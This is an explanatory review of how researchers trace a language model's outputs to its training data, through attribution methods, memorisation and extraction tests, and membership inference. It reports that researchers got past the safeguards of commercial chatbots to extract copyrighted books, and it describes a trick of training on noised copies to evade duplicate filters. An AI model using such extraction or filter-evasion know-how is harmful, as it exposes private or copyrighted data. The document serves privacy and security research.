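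The strongest of eleven text-search methods placed a correct source in its top ten for 37.3% of questions on average. Adding a measure of whether each document pushed the model's internal state towards the answer raised this to 42.3%. A small network trained on answers with known sources did best, at 52.2%. The researchers used the anti-documents as examples of wrong choices when training it.

Li and colleagues say they measured support, and they treat cause as a separate question for influence methods. They didn't retrain the models without the articles. Because the articles were invented, the answers almost certainly came from them, but the test doesn't show which version of an article taught the model the fact. The best method also needs hundreds or thousands of answers with known sources before it can trace one with an unknown source. A company could produce these by questioning its model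 about its own files, although some of the answers might come from other files.

### Repeated facts and lookalike documents

Earlier tests differed in so many ways that researchers couldn't tell why BM25 won some and lost others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, changed one thing at a time. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, and varied the number of documents that stated each fact.

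When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in fifty, less than 10% of TRAK's top fifty results were correct. EK-FAC's accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added distractors, documents that followed the wording of the test question but described an irrelevant function, TRAK's score fell to nearly zero. BM25 performed well throughout because each function had a unique name.

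Yu and colleagues traced much of this to how the methods calculate the gradient. For a token that the model gives probability p, the loss has this gradient:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

The factor 1 − p is close to zero when the model gives a word a high probability. If the trained model gives the launch date in memo 1 a probability of 0.98, the date's factor is 0.02. An unimportant word with a probability of 0.3 has a factor of 0.7, 35 times as large. So the better the model has learned the secret, the less the secret contributes to the memo's score. Averaging over all the words in the memo reduces that contribution further.

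The researchers switched to the second loss, negative log-odds, which doesn't have this factor, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult case, with distractors and fifty documents per fact, gradient similarity originally found 1% of the right documents. The first change alone raised this to 35%, the second alone to 30%, and both together to 100%. Across all the settings, the two changes improved the results of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

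Training used the ordinary loss, so the new scores no longer estimate what removing one document would do. This is an advantage for the two B memos, because leave-one-out influence gives each of them a score near zero. The new scores also identify groups of documents that affect the model's accuracy. On a separate collection of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by at most 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

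This is the most encouraging result so far for finding a leaked fact, but the conditions were favourable. Each answer was a single token, each model learned one kind of task, and the best number of tokens to average varied by task. An officer who didn't know the right source would have no way to choose that number.

### When the scores fail to predict a removal

Deng and colleagues tested a method that follows the training run. They left an example out of one training step, continued training from there, and compared the actual effect with the method's estimate. In a Llama model with a billion weights, the older version of the method, which assumes a simpler update rule than AdamW's, had a rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the real effects. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) Their version for AdamW raised this to between 0.28 and 0.67.

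Most of the remaining error came from approximating a curve with a straight line at every step. These errors grow with step size and accumulate over more steps. The correlation was 0.67 with the smallest steps tested and 0.28 with the largest. Estimates are therefore most reliable for data used near the end of a run with small steps. That helps a company that adds its restricted files in a short fine-tuning stage, but not someone tracing a document from early in pretraining.

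Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence scores on a habit instead of a fact. To find what teaches a model to decline questions that have no answer, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One highly ranked example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a response explaining that a fictional character doesn't have one. They then deleted the examples at one end of the ranking or doubled their weight, and retrained the models.

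Changing the examples' weights had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction, and changing them by other amounts didn't help. But the scores did contain some useful information. When the researchers instead rewrote the responses in the same examples to encourage or discourage declining, the models' behaviour shifted strongly in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

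This is a serious failure, because influence functions are meant to predict the effect of deleting data. The formula describes a tiny change in one example's weight, whereas Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at once. A habit such as declining to answer also probably has thousands of sources, so other examples can make up for the missing ones. Yu and colleagues found much larger effects for facts, which suggests that the effect of deletion is more predictable when a model learned something from a limited number of documents. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies used different models and amounts of data.

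### Methods that disagree

If the methods agreed with each other, an investigator would at least have some evidence that they had found the responsible data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared twelve methods across seven models and five sets of fine-tuning data. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's numerical summaries of the text, and shared words.

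One test takes two training documents and uses one attribution method's scores to predict which of them another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, they exceeded 65% only for shared words and text summaries. Correlations over the whole ranking were generally low between families. Even within the gradient family, rankings corrected for curvature had a negligible correlation with rankings by plain gradient similarity.

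The methods measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick a method that supports their claim, even after other methods had failed to support it. A publisher seeking payment could try all twelve and present the one that ranks its books highest, while the model's developer presents the one that ranks them lowest. If each of four unrelated methods has a 10% chance of putting an irrelevant file in its top tenth, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Agreeing on a method before anyone sees the scores would prevent this selective choice, but it wouldn't make the chosen method accurate.

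### Tracing a trait instead of an exact answer

Influence functions usually start from the exact words of one answer, so they can pick out irrelevant documents because of unimportant words in it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes find a direction v in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil or flattering the user. The strength of the trait on text x is then v · a(x), where a(x) is the activations on x. Concept Influence uses the same influence formula as before, but the behaviour f is this strength instead of the loss on the answer.

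Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions on four sets of fine-tuning data that make models behave badly in general, such as bad medical advice or code with security flaws. Half the examples in each set were harmful. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the most influential and trained the model again. On all four sets, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the evil trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. For one answer about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and free speech law, ordinary influence functions pointed to data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to data about crime and conspiracy theories.

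Simpler methods that compare each example's activations with v, without computing gradients, were up to 20 times as fast. The fastest of them was used to select the safest 5% of a real collection of conversations. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on everything (both scored 67) and had an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. But this method sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples didn't resemble the behaviour being traced, as with a set of wrong answers to maths problems.

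Interpretability thus helps to trace a broad trait. Kowal and colleagues did not test single facts, and a fact such as "project B launches on 14 May" may have no clear direction in the model. If it does, the company could in principle use that direction to trace the advice to avoid mid-May, where the exact words are little help. To find the direction, the company would first need to know the secret and have varied examples of text that conveys it.

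### Naming the B memos

If the company fine-tuned its model on 10,000 files and only the two B memos contain the launch date, any list of ten suspect files will include at least eight that don't contain it. A method that did as well as the best one in *DataDignity* would leave both memos off the list in about 48% of cases. The 35% precision that Sindlinger and colleagues measured for facts doesn't carry over directly, because their facts had at least ten sentences to find. It does suggest that many of the other files on the list would mention project B or some other launch, which could convince a hurried reader.

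If the answer states the date, BM25 is probably the best place to start. The collection is small, the date and B's name are distinctive, and a keyword search can find both memos even if each has little influence by itself. The officer could then test whether the memos caused the answer by retraining the model without them, repeating the runs to allow for randomness. If the model only advises avoiding mid-May, keyword search has far fewer distinctive terms to match, and the officer would have to rely on methods whose mistakes are harder to notice.

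These methods also always produce a ranking, so each would put ten files at the top of its list even if the model had guessed 14 May. In the tests with known sources, researchers asked only about facts that they had put into the training data or had shown to depend on it. The results therefore measure how often a method misses the right file, but not how often it names a file when no file was responsible. An officer considering disciplinary action, or a court considering damages, would need to know how often that happens.

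For the largest commercial models, even the first number is unknown. The tests that established sources by retraining or inventing facts used models with at most 8 billion weights. Ruis and colleagues studied models with up to 35 billion weights and Grosse and colleagues up to 52 billion, but neither group could pretrain its models again without the documents it had found. Invented facts remove the need to repeat pretraining, but researchers add them at the end of training in a small, tidy collection, whereas a real fact may appear in hundreds of versions throughout pretraining. The trend that Chang and colleagues found suggests that larger models might be easier to trace, but Yu and colleagues' results with repeated facts suggest the opposite. A developer could plant invented facts throughout the training data of its next large model and count how often each method found them, which would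 give an error rate for that model and that kind of fact.

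## Memorisation: when training data can be read back out

Attribution methods always produce a list of possible sources. If the model's answer contains a whole page from one of B's files, the officer may not need that list to identify the source. Whether the match proves that the text came from the file depends on what the prompt contained and how likely the same words would have been if the model had not been trained on it. Researchers also define memorisation in several ways, so the same file may count as memorised under one definition but not another.

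### Reciting, completing and depending

A passage is *extractable* if some prompt makes the model produce it. This definition covers almost any text, because a user can paste in a passage and ask the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with 3,000 passages from a model's training data and 3,000 others, and the model repeated both kinds equally often. A cleverer method is to look for a prompt shorter than the passage it produces. This worked for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark a basketball player made long after the same model's training had ended.

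In *discoverable extraction*, a tester splits a training passage in two, usually into halves of 50 tokens, prompts the model with the first half and checks whether it continues with exactly the second. In the standard version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same continuation every time and the result is either yes or no.

The standard test for memorisation can miss a passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage on which a model with 12 billion weights got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so the test failed. Once given that token, the model ranked every remaining correct token first. If it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many deployed systems do, it would produce the whole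 passage 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a probability. If p is the chance that the model produces the exact passage in one try, the chance that it does so at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1%. In 100 tries, the passage has a 63% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that to 95% takes about 300 tries. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can skip these tries and compute p in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. For a long passage, this product is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage would have a probability of only 0.5%.

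Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 32 billion weights on Wikipedia passages from its training data. They could extract 1.42% of the passages word for word, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

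*Counterfactual memorisation* asks whether the model needed the document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

They measured performance as the share of tokens in x that a model predicted correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the same models could score all the documents. Unusual text, such as text in capital letters, tables and foreign languages, scored highest, followed by news reports of specific events. Pages written from a template scored close to zero.

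Duplication makes text easier to extract but lowers its counterfactual score. A paragraph that appears in a hundred emails has a low score because the model can still learn it from the other 99 when one is removed. Among documents with near-copies, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of copies.

Their method does handle the two B memos better than leave-one-out influence does. Memo 1 had a leave-one-out influence of only 0.02 because memo 2 was always in the training data and supplied the same date. In a random quarter of the data, memo 2 is usually missing. If performance means the probability of giving the launch date, models trained with memo 1 average ¼ × 0.92 + ¾ × 0.90 = 0.905, and models trained without it average ¼ × 0.90 + ¾ × 0 = 0.225. Memo 1's score is the difference, 0.68. With ten other copies instead of one, only about 6% of the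 models trained without memo 1 would lack the date, and the score would fall to about 0.05.

### Why models memorise

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages from a language model, including rare and sensitive ones, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023, they found that the amount of memorised text grows with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appears in the training data, according to *Bits and Memories* (2026).

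Newer experiments show how strongly repetition and model size can affect memorisation. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a model correctly continued passages in 0.9% of attempts when they appeared once in its training data and in 48.5% when they appeared ten or more times, though only 26 passages were repeated that often. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same text. The smallest, with about 350 million weights, completed 76,648 passages from their openings, and the largest, with 2.8 billion, completed 175,813.

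Repetition explains why a model can recite a software licence, but not why it would retain something it saw in only one document. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model has to do so if its accuracy is to come close to the best possible. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to examples, and relies on four premises:

1. The data has a *long tail*, meaning many rare kinds of example that together make up a substantial share of all cases.
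2. The training method doesn't know in advance how common each kind is.
3. It can't work out the label of a rare example from the rest of the data.
4. Learning the label of one example improves predictions for others of the same kind.

Suppose a classifier trains on 50,000 photos of birds, and one species appears in a single photo. Memorising that photo's label will help if the species makes up about one in 50,000 of all bird photos, because it may well turn up again, but is practically useless if the species is far rarer. A single photo isn't enough to tell which is the case, so a training method can only get the benefit of the useful labels by memorising the useless ones as well.

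Feldman calculates how much error increases without memorisation for 50,000 kinds of example, with frequencies inversely proportional to their rank, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A classifier that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier, which is about 15% with ten labels. Some practical support comes from training with strict differential privacy, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels and reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on one set of images. But such training can also hamper learning in other ways, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole loss.

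Feldman's classifier has to retain the species name, not the photo, so the argument doesn't imply that a language model must be able to recite a document. The argument also sets a high standard of accuracy, and a developer may accept less. *SoK* (2023) points out that many memorised rare examples, such as mislabelled ones, don't help with any test case. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets.

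B's launch date fits the third premise because a model couldn't work it out from anything outside B's files. But retaining the date improves accuracy only on questions about B's launch. If the company doesn't want the model to answer those questions, it loses nothing by training a model that doesn't retain the date.

### Recovering books

A copyright case is usually about particular books, so an average rate of extraction doesn't help much. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. A book's *coverage* is the share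 of its characters that fall in at least one extracted passage.

The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds. All three models were trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both titles.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
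| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The larger Llama 3.1 model memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. It memorised very little of most books, so being in the training data was far from enough for a book to be memorised. A low average also didn't rule out extensive memorisation of a particular book.

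These figures come from prompting the model with the book's own text at every step, which requires already having the book. Cooper and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 with only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. This was an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

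Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They measured the share of a book that appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. They recovered 95.8% of one *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and the researchers didn't try to recover as much as possible from each. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

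### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits. If a model gives a text probability q, the text takes log₂(1/q) bits to encode using that model. Memorisation is the number of bits by which training on the text shortens this encoding. For ordinary text, the paper also subtracts what a reference model trained on much more data could predict, so that a correct sum or a common phrase doesn't count as memorised.

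To find the most a model can store, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model gives one of these strings a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, encoding it takes only 100 bits, so the model has stored the other 604. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

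Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.0 for adapters on one model. Capacity seems to depend a good deal on what the model stores and how long it trains.

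At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, so it could have retained at most a tiny part of that text word for word. But B's launch date takes only about 8.5 bits to store, less than the capacity of three weights, so the limit on total storage doesn't prevent a model from memorising a particular secret.

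Fine-tuning is different. Suppose the company's 10,000 files average 500 tokens each and it trains an adapter with 10 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, the adapter could store 20 million bits, or 4 bits for each of the 5 million tokens. GPT-3's perplexity of 10.5 on scientific abstracts, from the earlier comparison with retrieval, means it needed about 3.4 bits per token to encode them. If the company's files are about as predictable, the adapter has room to store all of them word for word. A short training run would probably not fill that space, but the company can't rely on a lack of room to prevent memorisation, as it might with pretraining.

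### Answers without a matching file

In the earlier case, one memo puts the launch 30 days after a trade fair and the other gives the fair's date. A model that retained both facts could answer "14 May", but neither memo contains that date, so a search for it would find nothing. Prompting the model with the opening of each memo might show that it had memorised both, but not that it used them in this answer.

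*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model, because it can combine them to handle cases it never saw. Comparing texts by meaning may catch some leaks of memorised text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used numerical summaries of text and argued that they reveal leaks that string matching may miss.

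Counterfactual tests don't need matching words, because they can measure how a document changes a model's performance on another text. In Zhang and colleagues' small models, however, a document that strongly affected performance on another text usually shared long stretches of wording with it. They suspected that more capable models would show strong effects between texts that share only their meaning. Two years later, Grosse and colleagues found that English passages influenced answers in Korean and Turkish, which fits that suspicion.

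### Text the model never saw word for word

A model can also reproduce a passage that has no exact copy in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the 50-token passages that each of their models could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained each model from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

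Near-copies explained most of this. One passage came from a genealogy website that uses the same paragraph for thousands of surnames, so deleting the paragraph about one family left almost identical paragraphs about the others. For every such passage the researchers looked up in the original training data, they found near-copies that the filter would have missed. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model, many of the passages it had to delete were software licences and other boilerplate.

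Liu and colleagues then used a much stricter filter that removed any stretch of text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage. This deleted about 31% of the training data, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages. Most of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model producing a distinctive passage without related text in its training data.

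They also showed that someone could exploit this. They made many copies of a recent text, replaced about half of the tokens in each copy at random, and fine-tuned models on the copies. Even a model with half a billion weights then reproduced the original, because each copy preserved different parts of it. A search for long strings shared with the original would not have flagged any of those training files.

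These results weaken the case for a narrow definition of "in the training data" more than the case for using matches as evidence. The model wasn't trained on the exact passage, but it was trained on the information in it, which is usually what matters for restricted data. If memo 1's main paragraph also appears in a forwarded email with a different greeting, a match is still good evidence of a leak from B's files, though not from memo 1 in particular.

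### How long a match has to be

Morris and colleagues doubt that producing a passage proves memorisation, because a model can also produce it by generalising. When they trained models on large amounts of text with all duplicates removed, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so all the apparent extraction in these models came from generalisation.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the right comparison separates the two. They gave a model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended.

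| Length of the continuation | Training passages completed | Newer passages completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10 tokens, the model completed newer passages about a quarter as often as training passages, so counting every match as memorisation would have badly overstated it. With 50 tokens, at most a couple of the newer passages matched, and the researchers traced the one false match behind their error rate to text that had probably been in the training data. A long match of distinctive text is therefore strong evidence that the training data contained that text or something very close to it, but a short match is weak evidence.

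A company could use the same comparison on memo 1. It would write 999 memos in the same style about invented projects, keep them out of training, and calculate the model's probability for each. If k of them score at least as high as memo 1, the statistic is

(k + 1) / (999 + 1)

If none does, the result is 0.001, meaning that a memo the model had never seen would score that well at most once in a thousand times, provided the invented memos are comparable. Comparable memos are hard to write, because a reused paragraph or a real client's name could change the scores.

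The test can't show whether a model memorised a bare date, because the model could give the date by chance. To judge such an answer, the officer would need to know how often a model trained without B's files gives the same date. The officer should also check the log for documents in the prompt, since a model can copy a whole page from a retrieved file without having memorised any of it.

### When nothing comes out

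If the officer asks the model for a passage 100 times and it never appears, the model probably produces the passage no more than about 3% of the time, because at 3% the chance of 100 failures in a row is just under 5%. A rate of 1% is still quite possible, and at that rate staff who sent the same prompt 1,000 times would see the passage about ten times.

A different prompt can also extract text that an earlier one did not. The share of the novel *Beloved* that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract from the large Llama 3.1 model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. With a commercial system, extraction may also fail because safeguards block text that the model has memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so it is unclear how much more of the book it had memorised.

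A model can memorise a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the large Llama 3.1 model's training data, with a newer book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but the researchers calculated that it would reliably produce only 12.3% within 100,000 tries per passage. Some memorised passages in the books they studied were so improbable that producing one would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise treats successful extraction as evidence of memorisation but doesn't treat failed extraction as evidence that none occurred.

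An officer concerned only with what staff might see can reasonably ignore those passages, but a regulator who wants to know whether the weights still contain someone's records can't. With access to the weights, either would do better to calculate the text's probability than to wait for it to appear. A very low probability applies only to that wording after that prompt, so an employee may still get a paraphrase of the same secret by asking a different question.

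## Membership: showing that a record was in the training set

Membership inference can succeed even if a model never reproduces a record, because the model only has to perform a little better on the record than it would have without training on it. For some data, membership itself is sensitive. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked models trained on hospital discharge records, where showing that someone's record is in the data reveals that they were in hospital.

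### From a score to a test

The simplest attack calculates the model's loss on a text and calls the text a member if the loss is below a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds with the *AUC*, the probability that the test ranks a random member as more likely to be in the training set than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

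*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed why an attack's average accuracy can mislead. On an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the loss attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, and so does a memo that is mostly the company's standard disclaimer.

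Their own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), allows for how easy each record is:

1. Train many comparison models on random halves of a large collection, so that about half of them train on the record and half don't.
2. Calculate each model's score on the record. For a classifier that gives the right label a probability p, the score is log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
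3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that didn't.
4. Calculate the suspect model's score s, and compare the heights of the two curves there:

Λ = (height of the "trained with" curve at s) / (height of the "trained without" curve at s)

Suppose all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. On memo 1, comparison models average 2 if they trained on it and 0 if they didn't. On a page of boilerplate, the averages are 3.2 and 3.0. The suspect model scores 2.5 on the memo and 3.3 on the boilerplate. Λ is about 20 for the memo and 1.04 for the boilerplate, so there is good evidence that the model trained on the memo and almost none about the boilerplate. The loss attack would have picked the boilerplate as the more likely member.

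By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can identify more members at a given false positive rate than one that uses the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to one score and assumes the scores follow bell curves. Even so, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of the members for one image model and 1.4% for a small language model trained for 20 passes over its data. The loss attack identified 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively.

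LiRA needs many comparison models. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), LiRA does little better than guessing with only two, though a later attack called RMIA can work with one to four. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes an attack that trains no comparison models. It uses the curvature of the suspect model's loss, as influence functions do, to estimate how much the score could have varied.

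### Ten true hits and 999 false ones

When few of the tested documents were in the training set, even a test that rarely flags non-members can produce mostly false positives. Suppose a test flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, and an investigator runs it on 100,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training set. It correctly flags 10 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 non-members, so only about 1% of the flagged documents are members.

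| Members among 100,000 documents | False positive rate | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

The last row resembles most published tests, in which half the candidates are members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's near-perfect precision fell sharply when members were rarer and developers had taken standard steps against overfitting. It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, not to identify a few as definite members.

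A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which is ten here. If an officer already has good reason to think memo 1 was in the training set, with odds of about even, a positive result raises the odds to about ten to one and is worth taking seriously. Most positive results from a scan of the whole archive, however, would be false alarms.

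### Results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights. The AUC was below 0.6 for nearly every kind of text, and computer code was the main exception. The models had made only about one pass over a huge training set, so a single document left little trace. But the attacks used at most one comparison model, so it remained unclear whether stronger attacks would succeed.

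Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 comparison models to test LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. With one training pass over a typical amount of data for each model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. Guessing would have got about 500 right, because half the candidates were members. Many verdicts on individual texts also changed with the random order of the training data.

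If a company fine-tunes a model on B's files, making several passes over them at the end of training, the files are probably easier to detect than pretraining results suggest. When Hayes and colleagues pretrained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Another model reached 0.797 after ten passes. Texts that a model saw late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

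*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of two benchmarks from 2026 that use public models with fully public training data. It counts text used to train a model before a certain checkpoint as members and text scheduled for training after it as non-members. The models' developers had shuffled the text before training, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, none of the six attacks tested had an AUC significantly above 0.5. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to test attacks that need many comparison models.

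*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion weights, across pretraining and later training stages. The best average AUC was 0.68, from one of the oldest and simplest attacks, which divides the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression. This adjusts for repetitive text, which is easy for any model to predict.

That average combines very different results for different kinds of data. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on problems from purpose-built maths datasets, compared with 0.59 on all other data. On one such maths dataset, attacks on the largest model were almost perfect. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because one of the maths datasets appeared only 1.5 times on average and was still easier to detect than web pages that appeared nine times.

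### Differences in date and topic

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large models. Many of them used texts from before the model's training as members and newer texts as non-members. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 onward. A reader can tell that an article about a 2023 election belongs to the second group without consulting the model.

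*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed how much this matters with a simple classifier that only counted the words in each article and did not use the model. According to Wang and colleagues, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published attack. Similarly, when Duan and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia non-members with newer articles, one attack's AUC against the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

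*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) says that such differences systematically inflate apparent memorisation and proposes a correction. But Shi and colleagues found that the error can go either way. When they stopped matching members and non-members for quality, date and wording, one attack's AUC on web pages about maths rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. A tester therefore can't correct for poor matching by subtracting a fixed amount from the AUC.

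### Why an outsider can't prove membership

Better matching makes for fairer research, but it may not help someone who has to convince a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue as follows:

1. To be convincing, a test must rarely accuse a developer who did not use the data.
2. The relevant false positive rate is the probability that a model trained *without* this record would still test positive for it.
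3. Measuring that probability requires models trained without the record but otherwise in the same way.
4. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.
5. So the outsider can't put a limit on the false positive rate.

Running the test on other texts known to be absent from the training set measures its error rate on those texts, not on the disputed one. Suppose half of all models trained without memo 1 would still give it a low loss by chance, and none would do so for any other unseen memo. Testing the other memos would give an estimated false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for memo 1 is 50%.

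Comparing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off reduces the difference in date between members and non-members. But this method can only test texts from that short period, and the developer may have last collected data from the source months before the cut-off, in which case none of the texts assumed to be members were in the training set.

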